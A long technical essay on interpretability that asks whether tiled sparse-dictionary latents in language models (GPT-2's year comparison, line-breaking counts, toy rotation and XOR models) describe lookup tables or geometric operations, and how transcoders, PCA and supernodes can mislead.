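A single unit accounts for half of the variance in this table. It is equally active for every start year and raises later years more than earlier ones. The best ten units account for 94%, and their ideal patterns are waves across the years. Most of the remaining variance comes from the sharpness of the cutoff, and copying the table exactly takes at least 99 units.

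There are at least two simple ways to make an exact copy. In the first, unit k is active when the start year is k or later, and it lowers the score of year k. For a start year of 60, units 0 to 60 are active, so the scores of all years up to and including 60 are lowered. In the second, unit k is active only when the start year is k, and it raises the scores of all later years.

Both versions give the same probabilities, but for a start year of 60 the first uses 61 active units and the second uses one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second, for the same reason it favours "_6 + _9" latents in addition. So a transcoder could learn a separate rule for each year even if the model's neurons had no such rules.

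### What the transcoders found

Dunefsky and colleagues analysed this task in the paper that introduced transcoders. They ran a transcoder for the layer 10 MLP on all 100 start years and looked at the latents whose activations varied most. Each of these latents was active for start years in certain ranges, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. The model recovered most of its original performance with only a handful of these latents switched on, but needed many more neurons to do as well. Adding the 24th latent on their list made performance drop sharply, because it raised the logits of all years about equally.

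The interpretability company Goodfire later trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the whole of GPT-2 Small, as reported in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The CLT has 589,824 latents, with an average of 79 active at once (its L0), and it reached 59% token accuracy. Goodfire built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers took the 16 latents with the strongest edges to it. They then ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, to see when each latent was active and which years it promoted.

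These are some of the latents they singled out as clear or interesting:

| Start years for which the latent is active | Effect on the predicted year |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Raises years after about 12, most strongly those above 60 |
| Nearly all | Raises years above about 15 and lowers earlier ones |
| 6 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30 and lowers later ones |
| 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
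| Below 27 | Raises early years and lowers later ones |
| Odd years | Raises even years and lowers odd ones |
| Mainly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 |

Goodfire found the first two latents puzzling because they hardly depend on the start year. The first raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. But the calculation above shows that such a unit can contribute much of the effect, as long as other units set the cutoff. Some of the model's own neurons also behave this way. Hanna and colleagues mention that the fourth most important neuron in layer 10 raises later years whatever the start year. Goodfire compared its latents with only the top three neurons, so the contrast probably looks greater than it is.

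The narrow latents are more relevant to the lookup-table reading. Goodfire's researchers wrote that latents like the one for year 11 look more like "special-case lookups" than the neurons do. These latents imperfectly resemble the second construction, which has one unit per year. The latent for 6 to 14 isn't a correct rule by itself, because when the start year is 14 it raises 11, 12 and 13, which are too early, and other latents have to correct it.

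The latent for year 11 is also less specific than its row in the table suggests. In ordinary text, it is active before many numbers under 30, including in timestamps, dates and forum posts. It depends on the number 11 only within this sentence template. Goodfire couldn't explain the discrepancy, which affected many of the latents. A latent's range on a set of nearly identical prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what it represents elsewhere.

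### Did the choice of prompt create the narrow latents?

Goodfire's researchers say their results may depend on having selected every latent from a single prompt. That selection can't explain why a latent is narrow, because they measured its range on about 100 start years. But it does mean that every latent they examined had to be active for 1711. They suspect many similar latents exist for other start years, but they didn't look for them, so we don't know whether narrow latents cover the whole century.

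They also suggest that averaging each latent's importance over many prompts might remove distractors and reveal a circuit closer to the one Hanna and colleagues found. But averaging automatically lowers the scores of narrow latents. A latent that matters for one start year in 100 keeps a hundredth of its score, while one that matters equally for all of them keeps its full score. The list would therefore look cleaner even if the dictionary split the years among many narrow latents. Building a graph for each start year and combining the lists would be more informative.

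Dunefsky and colleagues' earlier transcoder analysis suggests that the single prompt isn't the whole explanation, since they selected latents across all 100 start years and still found some tuned to ranges. However, their method has the opposite bias, because they ranked latents by how much their activations varied, and a latent equally active for every start year would have come last. This may be why only Goodfire noticed latents that ignore the start year.

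### Does GPT-2 use the order of the years?

Hanna and colleagues also looked for a geometric account of the comparison. They applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the important MLPs and found that the start years lay in order along a curve. The outputs of an important attention head showed the same order, but those of an irrelevant head did not. The token embeddings already had this order, except for the years 02 to 09, which formed a separate cluster.

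But the model doesn't seem to depend much on this curve. Removing the directions that contained it hardly changed performance. Hanna and colleagues also erased all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, and the preference for valid years fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, removing the character-count subspace badly damaged the prediction of newlines.

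GPT-2's mistakes don't settle the matter either. It continues "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY itself, where YY stands for any two digits. Given a sentence about a war that ended in 17YY and started in 17-something, it predicts a later year, using the same circuit as before. These mistakes suggest it has no general ability to compare numbers, but a model that could compare numbers perfectly using geometry might also do so in the wrong sentence. Hanna and colleagues think the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. They say it could be a lookup table, in which the attention heads deliver the start year and the MLPs raise the probabilities of the years they have memorised as later.

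So we can't dismiss the narrow latents here as fragments of a known geometric operation. We also can't conclude that the model has a separate rule for each year, because a transcoder would tend to produce narrow latents in either case.

### Four other kinds of order

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked in four other tasks for the geometry found in line breaking. They studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

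For each variable, they averaged the activations at each value and counted how many directions were needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. They also used existing SAEs to plot tuning curves for the Gemma models, and called a latent selective if its peak activation was more than three times its mean. No such SAEs existed for Qwen3-4B, so they couldn't look for tiling in that model.

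| Variable | Directions needed | Selective latents among the top 20 (Gemma 2B, 9B) | Highest twist score (Gemma 2B, 9B, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 |
| Table row | 1 to 4 | 8, 10 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Indentation | 2 to 3 | 7, 8 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 |
| Order of magnitude | 4 to 5 | 12, 10 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 |

Table columns also needed only one direction in all three models. Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table columns form clean one-dimensional curves that latents tile, as in line breaking. But if one direction holds nearly all the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, unlike the character-count curve in line breaking, which bends through six directions.

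An outlier also weakens the evidence for brackets in Gemma-2-2B. The average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 all point in almost the same direction. That outlier is enough to put most of the variance along a single line, whether or not the other depths are in order. The latents fit this pattern only partly, since one detects depth 0 but another increases steadily with depth and a third peaks at the maximum. A probe for bracket depth was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones, compared with 9% for guessing. Table columns are a better example, since probes identified them with at least 98% accuracy in every model.

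Bassi and Tomar attribute the difference between tasks to whether the model can read the variable from the current token. They say it can do this for bracket depth and table column, so it doesn't need to construct them, while indentation and table row require information from other positions. This explanation is doubtful for brackets, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 as at depth 9, and the model can only tell them apart by keeping track of the earlier brackets.

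Orders of magnitude had no clear arrangement. Many latents were selective, but their tuning curves were erratic. This doesn't contradict the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, because Bassi and Tomar averaged all numbers with the same order of magnitude, such as those from 10 to 99. Positions on the period-10 dial roughly cancel out in that average, since each last digit occurs many times. Averaging would therefore miss most of the circles even if the model used them.

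### Twisting in Gemma and Qwen

The twist scores in the table measure how much an attention head's query matrix rearranges the averages. Bassi and Tomar calculated the distances between all pairs of averages before and after applying the matrix. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is 0 if all the distances keep their proportions.

The largest scores for indentation and order of magnitude were much higher in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar say they were four to ten times higher, but the maximum scores they list are only 2.4 to 3.8 times higher. A high score alone does not show that an operation is orderly. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most rearranged indentation kept its levels mostly in order, but those that rearranged orders of magnitude did not.

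A low score doesn't rule out a comparison by the head, either. A pure rotation scores 0 because it leaves every distance unchanged. The score also covers only the query side, so it could miss a Gemma head that aligns two curves, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three leading directions of a token's activation with those from a token with a different value. For indentation, this reduced a probe's accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while changing three random directions had almost no effect. They acknowledge that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it. They found tiling in Gemma and strong twisting in Qwen, so they have no example of both in the same computation.

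### The counting curve in open models

The character-count curve has held up better in other models. Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the curve in seven open models:

| Model | Layer where a linear probe works best | R² of the probe | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
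| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 has the weakest curve, and models in its family are also bad at the task, predicting between 12.3% and 19.7% of the newlines correctly. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% correctly, though it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky think training data matters more than size here, since some models have seen more text with fixed line widths.

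Two findings in the open models differ from the original work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A probe could read the count almost perfectly after layer 1 of Haiku, but in the open models it worked best between layers 3 and 18. The open models' curves also occupy fewer directions. Their clearest helix is in the first three directions, and the next three have less consistent structure, whereas Haiku's curve twists through all six.

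Using a single line width may explain part of this. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe can't distinguish the two. Haiku computes the characters remaining about a third of the way through its layers. If the open models also compute it in their middle layers, the probes may have picked it up instead of the count. Varying the width, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would separate the two.

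Using a single line width also makes the shape of the curve harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve makes one turn about every 155 characters in the plane of the two leading directions. This is close to the line width, and principal component analysis of many smooth paths tends to produce waves about as long as the range of the data. The period may therefore depend on how the researchers wrapped the text.

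Todd and colleagues independently found the curve at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 96.8% of the variance in three directions. Removing those directions greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random ones had little effect. They then trained the model to bring its average activations closer to a perfect helix, without training on its outputs. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on newlines reduced it to 4.6.

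This is good evidence that the helix matters, but the helix doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so training must also have changed something outside those coordinates. Individual tokens also follow the curve less closely than the averages do, and before training, an ideal helix captured 69% of the variance among tokens.

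In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer that predicts line breaks at one fixed width. A counting curve emerged abruptly during training, at about the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

### Tiled latents with misleading labels

Tiling also occurs in the open models. Sinii and Balagansky ranked the SAE latents of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 by how much their average activation varied with position in the line. In all three models, the top 20 latents peaked at positions spread over almost the whole line. For example, one latent in Llama peaked near character 62, and one in Gemma near 69. GPT-2's tuning curves were less clean and were concentrated more towards the ends of the line.

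In Llama and Gemma, the latents' decoder vectors spanned a space that contained almost all of the average curve. This shows that some combination of the vectors can closely reproduce the curve, but not that the latents' actual activations produce such a combination.

Public dictionaries often include automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading passages where a latent is strongly active. Sinii and Balagansky found that these labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position, probably because what the passages have in common is the distance from the last line break, not a topic or a word. An analyst who relied on the labels could see a graph full of position latents without realising the model was counting. The tuning curves exposed the mistake, as the grids of sums did for mislabelled latents in the addition task.

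### The same comparison in other tasks

These reproductions concern the count. The best evidence outside Claude for the comparison between a current position and a target comes from three heads that Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen studied in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When a user asks for a sentence with a certain number of words, one head is most active early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third just before the end. Their ranges overlap, as those of Haiku's boundary heads do.

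The same heads also work when the prompt never states a length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen gave the model two random strings of equal length and then the beginning of a third. The model predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model usually predicted a shorter third string.

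The model represents these lengths in a similar way across tasks, even though their units differ. For each length in one kind of prompt, such as a number of words, the researchers found the length in another kind, such as a number of characters, with the most similar representation. The matching lengths were nearly proportional, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97. A separate set of rules for each task would not easily explain this, which suggests that the model uses one comparison for several kinds of length.

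### Which variables have a simple geometric description?

A geometric description should include both an ordered arrangement of values and an operation that the model performs on it. Researchers have found both for length in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For addition, they have found the circles that represent numbers and some of the neurons that combine them, but the account is less complete.

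For other variables, the evidence covers only part of the description. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that a pretrained model represents adjectives such as "gigantic" in order of size, but that each kind of order has its own subspace and there is no general direction for "more". Representations of table columns, and of indentation in Qwen3-4B, are also ordered, but there is no evidence of what the model does with that order. For attributes such as birth dates, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, changed a model's answers to questions like whether one footballer was born before another by changing activations within a low-dimensional subspace. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but not how it makes the comparison.

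Researchers looked for a simple arrangement of orders of magnitude in web text and didn't find one. For start years in GPT-2, they found an ordered curve, but removing it made little difference. GPT-2 is therefore an exception to the pattern in line breaking. It has latents tuned to narrow ranges, but researchers haven't established a geometric operation that could replace them.

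## Is the lookup-table reading false, or only longer?

Someone who takes narrow latents for stored rules can be wrong in two ways. The latents may describe the computation correctly but at needless length, or the dictionary may reach the answer by steps the model doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) treats these as separate problems, the first of simplicity and the second of mechanistic faithfulness. Olah's example of the first is a feature manifold that many latents approximate accurately, which makes the model harder to understand but doesn't make the description false. Unfaithfulness is more serious, because a false mechanism can match the model on familiar inputs and differ from it on new ones.

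### A true description at needless length

For line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lookup-table and geometric descriptions are both true. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the count latents fully describe the character count, and the weights between pairs of latents describe what the boundary heads do with it. The count can also be described as a curve, and what the heads do as a twist of that curve. They expect other geometric structures to have both kinds of description too, one of the whole and one made of local pieces.

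"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" calls the added complexity of describing the computation only through individual latents a "complexity tax". But it also considers any true and understandable description "a very non-trivial victory", and dictionary learning can find one automatically. The researchers first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone. This went badly because they hadn't separated the character count from the line width, didn't expect to find the width only on newline tokens, and were fitting probes for a single direction. They learned from the latents which variables to measure, and then they could plot the curves. Plotting a curve takes a lot of research time and requires a variable that someone can name and measure, so for many concepts the longer description may be the only one available.

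In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the lookup-table account of addition "accurate in some sense" but say it misses key structure. They also expect that capturing all of a model's computation in such small pieces would take a dictionary with an astronomical number of latents.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can depart from the layer it imitates. The layer computes the absolute value of every entry in a list of numbers. Two neurons per entry can do this exactly, using the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

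|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The training inputs were random lists in which each entry was either zero or between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the two latents per entry that one would hope for on these inputs. Olah then mixed in many copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer does not treat p specially, but the transcoder learned a latent that responded specifically to p and output the answer for all three nonzero entries. When p made up 5% of the data, the ordinary latents for those entries had also shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

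Sparsity explains this, because the correct solution needs three active latents on p, while the memorised solution needs only one. Memorisation required both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and its extent depended on the product of the two.

The memorised latent is false even though its output for p is right, because it makes each output depend on all three inputs, while each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input. Suppose the latent's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds that amount to each of the three outputs. On p, the outputs are (1, 1, 1), as they should be. If we lower the first input to 0.5, the layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

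The Jacobian is the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, using random vectors to estimate it with little computation. The penalty removed the memorised latent, but the latents for the three entries remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't present it as a finished solution, because a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with latents that are barely active but have very large weights. In a real model, many features share the same neurons, which blurs the Jacobian, so copying it perfectly may not be desirable either.

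One reply to this toy model is that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's computation, because it replaces one MLP at a time and has to match the real output each time. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. The toy model shows that some divergence is still possible. It doesn't show how common divergence is in language models, where a latent for one frequent input may reflect something the model really has memorised.

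### Tiles with the right answer and the wrong slope

The Jacobian also shows a fault in the twelve tiles that rotated a point on a circle. At 60 degrees, three latents are active, with encoder vectors at 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The original MLP rotates any input vector, so it preserves small changes in the vector's angle and length equally. The three latents respond five times as strongly to a change in length as to a change in angle, because their encoder vectors point mostly along the input vector. The cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the latents' Jacobian is 0.83.

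A finer tiling makes this worse. With 24 latents, three active at a time, the ratio rises from 5 to about 21 and the similarity falls to 0.74, even though the finer tiling reconstructs the point more accurately. As the angle changes, the transcoder's output changes mainly because one latent replaces another, and much less through the latents already active.

Something similar may happen in practice. On an 18-layer research model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the Jacobians of larger transcoders seemed to match the original MLP's less well. They note that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. Finer tiling could also contribute to the mismatch, though they didn't test that. Their proposed replacement for an MLP uses a sparse set of matrices, each active only under certain conditions. Each matrix transforms the whole vector, so a single one could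 in principle perform a rotation. With the same number of active units, this replacement matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than a transcoder did.

So a tiled description can be true at one scale and false at another. In this example, it correctly matches each input range to its output range, but it gives the wrong effect for a small change within an input range.

### A transcoder that skips a step

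CLTs can go wrong in another way, because their latents write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a small model that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. In the first layer, four neurons detect a difference within either pair. In the second, one neuron checks that both pairs contain a difference.

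The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly. Four each represented one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and four others detected pairs whose two values were the same. The CLT replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table, while separate transcoders for the two layers kept both steps.

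Here the lookup-table reading is false. The model's first layer never combines a or b with c or d, so it can't recognise a complete input. If we cancel the signal that a and b differ before it reaches the second layer, the original model's answer changes from true to false, but the CLT's circuit predicts no change.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an extra decoder vector adds less to the penalty than an extra active latent does. A common version of the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. Concatenating four vectors of equal length gives a vector only twice as long as one of them, whereas four separate latents would incur four times the penalty of one.

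A table of 16 inputs is tiny, and in a large model such tables might need too many latents to be worthwhile. Some evidence suggests that CLTs also make general computation look like memorisation in real models, but it is not conclusive. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence and reaches the word "sell", per-layer transcoders show general latents for lists of present-tense verbs combining with latents for selling, while the CLT graph looks more like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence, so the general step probably exists. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer transcoders could be adding structure that isn't there.

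Finding inputs on which the CLT gives wrong answers would also be more convincing. Even that would test only part of the claim, since two algorithms can agree on every input and still take different steps. For example, long multiplication and repeated addition give the same products by different steps. Goodfire's narrow year latents in GPT-2 came from a CLT, so some of them may be shortcuts of this kind.

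### What makes something a lookup table?

In the toy models, we can call a latent false because we know how the original works. For a real model, we have to define the difference between a table and a single operation in a way that we can test. What matters is whether the entries can vary independently. If tile i of the circle leads to the angle tᵢ, a table has twelve separate numbers t₀ to t₁₁. A rotation by s degrees sets all of them at once:

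tᵢ = 30i + s

The lookup table correctly lists what happens in each range even when the model computes the result with a rotation, but the reading becomes false if we add that the model stores the entries separately.

Regular entries don't prove that the model stores a single rule. Correct answers to addition problems are regular, so a model that had memorised each answer separately would still have a regular table. Better evidence comes from regularities that the task doesn't require, or from a change to the model that affects every entry at once. The boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues found provide the first kind of evidence, because each keeps roughly the same offset at every line width.

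### What the matrix of weights can show

Low rank in the weight matrix doesn't distinguish a rotation from a lookup table, because it shows only that the variable occupies few dimensions, which is true of both. If each of the twelve tiles led to a randomly chosen angle, the decoder vectors would still lie in the same plane as the encoder vectors of the next twelve latents, so the rank would still be at most 2.

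The diagonal band is more informative, because the random table doesn't produce one when we sort the latents by preferred angle. A stricter test is to estimate the offset from a few tiles and use it to predict the weights of the others. If the prediction works, one number summarises the table, so the shorter description is available. But a memorised table of correct answers would also pass this test.

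We could test whether the entries share parameters by changing the operation itself. For example, we could train the model to break lines of 40 to 60 characters a few characters early, then check whether it also breaks lines of 140 characters early. The change should spread to the longer lines if all the ranges share one twist, but it may not if each range has a separate rule. Some spread could have other causes, such as a general increase in the probability of a newline, so the experiment would need to control for that.

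### Between the tiles and beyond the range

A smooth response to values between tile centres is compatible with both a lookup table and a rotation, because overlapping table entries blend into each other. Sudden jumps, which a table might produce, would count against a rotation, provided they occur in the original model and not just in the transcoder.

Values outside the training range distinguish the two readings better. A lookup table has no entries for these values, but a rotation can still be applied to them. If the counts lay on a circle and 150 of them made one full turn, a model using rotation should mistake the 160th character for the 10th and behave as if the line had just begun, because both land on the same point. Haiku's curve doesn't close into a circle, so the actual prediction would have to be based on the curve's measured shape. This test, too, has to use the original model,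 because a transcoder may fail outside its training range for unrelated reasons.

### Moving the whole variable

Another test is to move the variable by the same amount from several starting values and record every downstream latent. If the model applies one operation to the whole curve, all the downstream tuning curves should shift equally, measured in units of the variable. A latent whose curve doesn't shift may depend on another copy of the variable, or on something only correlated with it.

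The replacement experiments on the character count moved the variable in this way, but a complete table would also give the right response at each average. Points between the averages provide some further evidence. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested such points in Llama 3.1 8B with questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

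Along the curve, the probability passed through the intermediate answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The middle columns below show how far the outputs strayed from the model's natural ones, with lower numbers being better:

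| Task | Straying along the curve | Straying along the line | Recovered path's fit to the curve (R²) | Straight line's fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The path they recovered followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though the fit for age was only moderate. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that straight-line steering pushed predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

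These results show that the curve matters for the output. They are weaker evidence about how the model computes the answer, because Feucht and colleagues found that most of the addition in this model happens in layer 18, well before layer 28. A lookup table whose outputs lay on the curve would also pass the same test.

### Why changing one latent can mislead

The usual check on an attribution graph is to suppress a latent and see what changes. For tiled latents, the result can be misleading. In the circle example, three latents represent an angle of 60 degrees, and the one at 60 is the most active. This is what happens to the reconstructed point when we change one of them:

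| Change | Resulting angle | Resulting length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60° | 1 |
| Remove the latent at 60° | 60° | 0.6 |
| Reverse the sign of the latent at 60° | 60° | 0.2 |
| Multiply the latent at 60° by −2 | 240° | 0.2 |
| Remove the latent at 30° | 74° | 0.72 |

Removing the most active latent leaves the angle exactly right, because its two neighbours balance each other. Removing a weaker neighbour moves the angle by 14 degrees. An analyst who ranked the latents by their effect on the angle would conclude that the most active one didn't matter.

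Stronger suppression causes a different problem. Multiplying the central latent by −2 sends the point to the opposite side of the circle, so the model may respond as if the angle were 240 degrees. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative multiples to change a model's output noticeably. In their acronym example, suppressing a latent that promotes a word's first letter had only a minor effect at −1 and a clear one at −5. On the character-count curve, the decoder vectors for some distant counts point in partly opposite directions, so strongly suppressing one tile could activate the tiles for a distant count.

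Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often ineffective or unreliable. If a latent covers one patch of a curved manifold, changing it alone pushes the activation off the manifold. Changing all the active latents that cover the manifold together, in the proportions found at another value, avoids most of these problems. Bhalla and colleagues also note that several tilings of the same manifold can be equally valid, so a latent's absence from a second dictionary doesn't show that the first dictionary was wrong.

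### How well do graphs predict interventions?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) emphasises that an attribution graph explains the replacement model first. The original model may work differently even if its outputs match. Intervening on internal activations is a stronger test than comparing outputs. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graph in turn and measured the change in the latents downstream. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of latents. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

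This is fairly good agreement for a ranking of pairs. But the comparison ignored signs, so a graph that had excitation and inhibition swapped could still score well. It also removed latents one at a time, which underestimates the importance of tiles whose neighbours can compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the whole local replacement model by perturbing it. After one layer, the directions of the effects still matched those in the original model well, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions diverged gradually and the sizes drastically, with larger errors in larger dictionaries. They suspect that freezing the normalisation partly causes the errors in size. An edge between tiles a layer or two apart is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges. We can't use either measurement to tell a table from a rotation, because a dictionary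 could predict interventions well with either.

### Curves that come from the analysis

The geometric reading can be mistaken too. Researchers usually find a curve by averaging the activations for each value and applying PCA, and both steps can create smooth shapes.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that can appear in the PCA of data with no oscillation. They can come from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more of the variance.

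Even a lookup table can produce such waves. Suppose 150 values form a ring and each has a separate direction. The activation for a value is the sum of its own direction and those of the next nine values, so neighbouring values overlap. The first two principal components then trace a perfect circle, although the model need not rotate anything. The top six components explain only 40% of the variance here, compared with 95% for Haiku's character counts, and that gap is a warning sign. But if each activation combines 50 directions instead of ten, the top six explain 90%, so high explained variance doesn't rule out a table with broad, overlapping entries.

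The slow waves in Haiku's count curve look roughly as phantom oscillations would, so the curve's shape is weak evidence by itself. The patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number representations are harder to explain this way, because smoothness alone tends to produce slow waves.

Averaging adds artefacts of its own. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) found wave-like components in a PCA of averaged brain recordings, and attributed them to small offsets between the underlying signals. If we subtract a bump from a slightly shifted copy of itself, the difference is positive on one side and negative on the other, which looks like a wave. Averaging can also hide sudden steps. If a latent always switches off abruptly, but at points that vary between 40 and 60 characters across documents, its average activation falls gradually over that range.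 Tuning curves are averages, so they're worth checking against individual tokens.

PCA can also hide a real curve. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) reanalysed measurements of 88 fossil teeth that seemed to form clusters in a PCA plot. Two other methods, one of which looks for holes and loops in data, showed a ring without clear clusters. A PCA plot without a curve is therefore not strong evidence for separate rules.

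Whatever the plot shows, we need to know whether the model uses the shape. The removal experiments clearly showed that Haiku uses it for character counts, but did not clearly show that GPT-2 uses it for start years.

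## How are tiled latents regrouped by hand?

When a graph has many similar latents, analysts usually merge them into supernodes. A supernode is a set of graph nodes, each representing one latent on one token, that an analyst names and treats as a single unit. The simplified circuit diagrams in many papers show supernodes as boxes with a few arrows between them. Merging works well for latents that represent words and topics, but for a tiled variable the analyst also needs to record where each latent sits in the variable's range.

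### How analysts form supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues may group latents that are active in similar contexts, that promote similar outputs, or that have similar edges, depending on what they want to show about the mechanism. In general, they want the members of each group, called a supernode, to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign.

The three latents on "Digital" in the acronym example are an easy case, because it makes no difference which of them is most active.

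Some supernodes include latents that mostly respond to something other than what the supernode's label names. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" supernode contains latents for the name Michael, latents for other celebrities, and one latent that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A supernode therefore groups latents by what they have in common on one prompt, and the same grouping may make no sense on another.

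Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that it was unclear what properties a good supernode should have, because people had always grouped latents by hand. They propose, among other properties, that a supernode's members shouldn't have opposite effects on the output, since these would partly cancel out when the whole group is steered. In the line-breaking graph, for example, break predictors and break suppressors push the newline's score in opposite directions, so merging them would hide the decision.

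Grouping by hand is also slow. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that it takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. They examined 15 graphs that other researchers had annotated by hand. These had an average of 6.6 supernodes with about five latents each, or roughly 34 latents per graph. Graphs at the pruning level they used have around 585 latents, so most latents are never grouped into a supernode.

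Ameisen and colleagues also say that grouping probably loses information and makes prompts hard to compare. For example, the twelve "during" prompts shared no single latent, so a "say during" supernode has to have different members on different prompts, and the analyst has to judge whether two such groups represent the same step. Larger dictionaries make this worse because their latents are more specific, but a smaller dictionary would capture less of the model's computation.

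### Why a tiled variable needs a coordinate

If we merge all the character-count latents into one supernode called "count", the graph for line breaking becomes much shorter, with arrows from "count" and "line width" to "characters remaining". But the graph is then the same for a line that is nearly full and a line that has just begun. Unlike the "Digital" latents, the count latents aren't interchangeable, because the model represents the length of the line by which of them are active.

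Merging also discards the operation itself. In the circle example, the nine edges between the active latents add up to 6.83, and they would add up to the same number if the MLP rotated the angle by 90 degrees instead of 30. A single arrow with a strength of 6.83 can't distinguish the two rotations. To do that, we have to keep each latent's preferred angle and average these angles on both sides, weighted by activation:

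| Angle on the prompt | Rotation | Active source latents | Active target latents | Sum of edges | Average source angle | Average target angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 30° | 30°, 60°, 90° | 60°, 90°, 120° | 6.83 | 60° | 90° |
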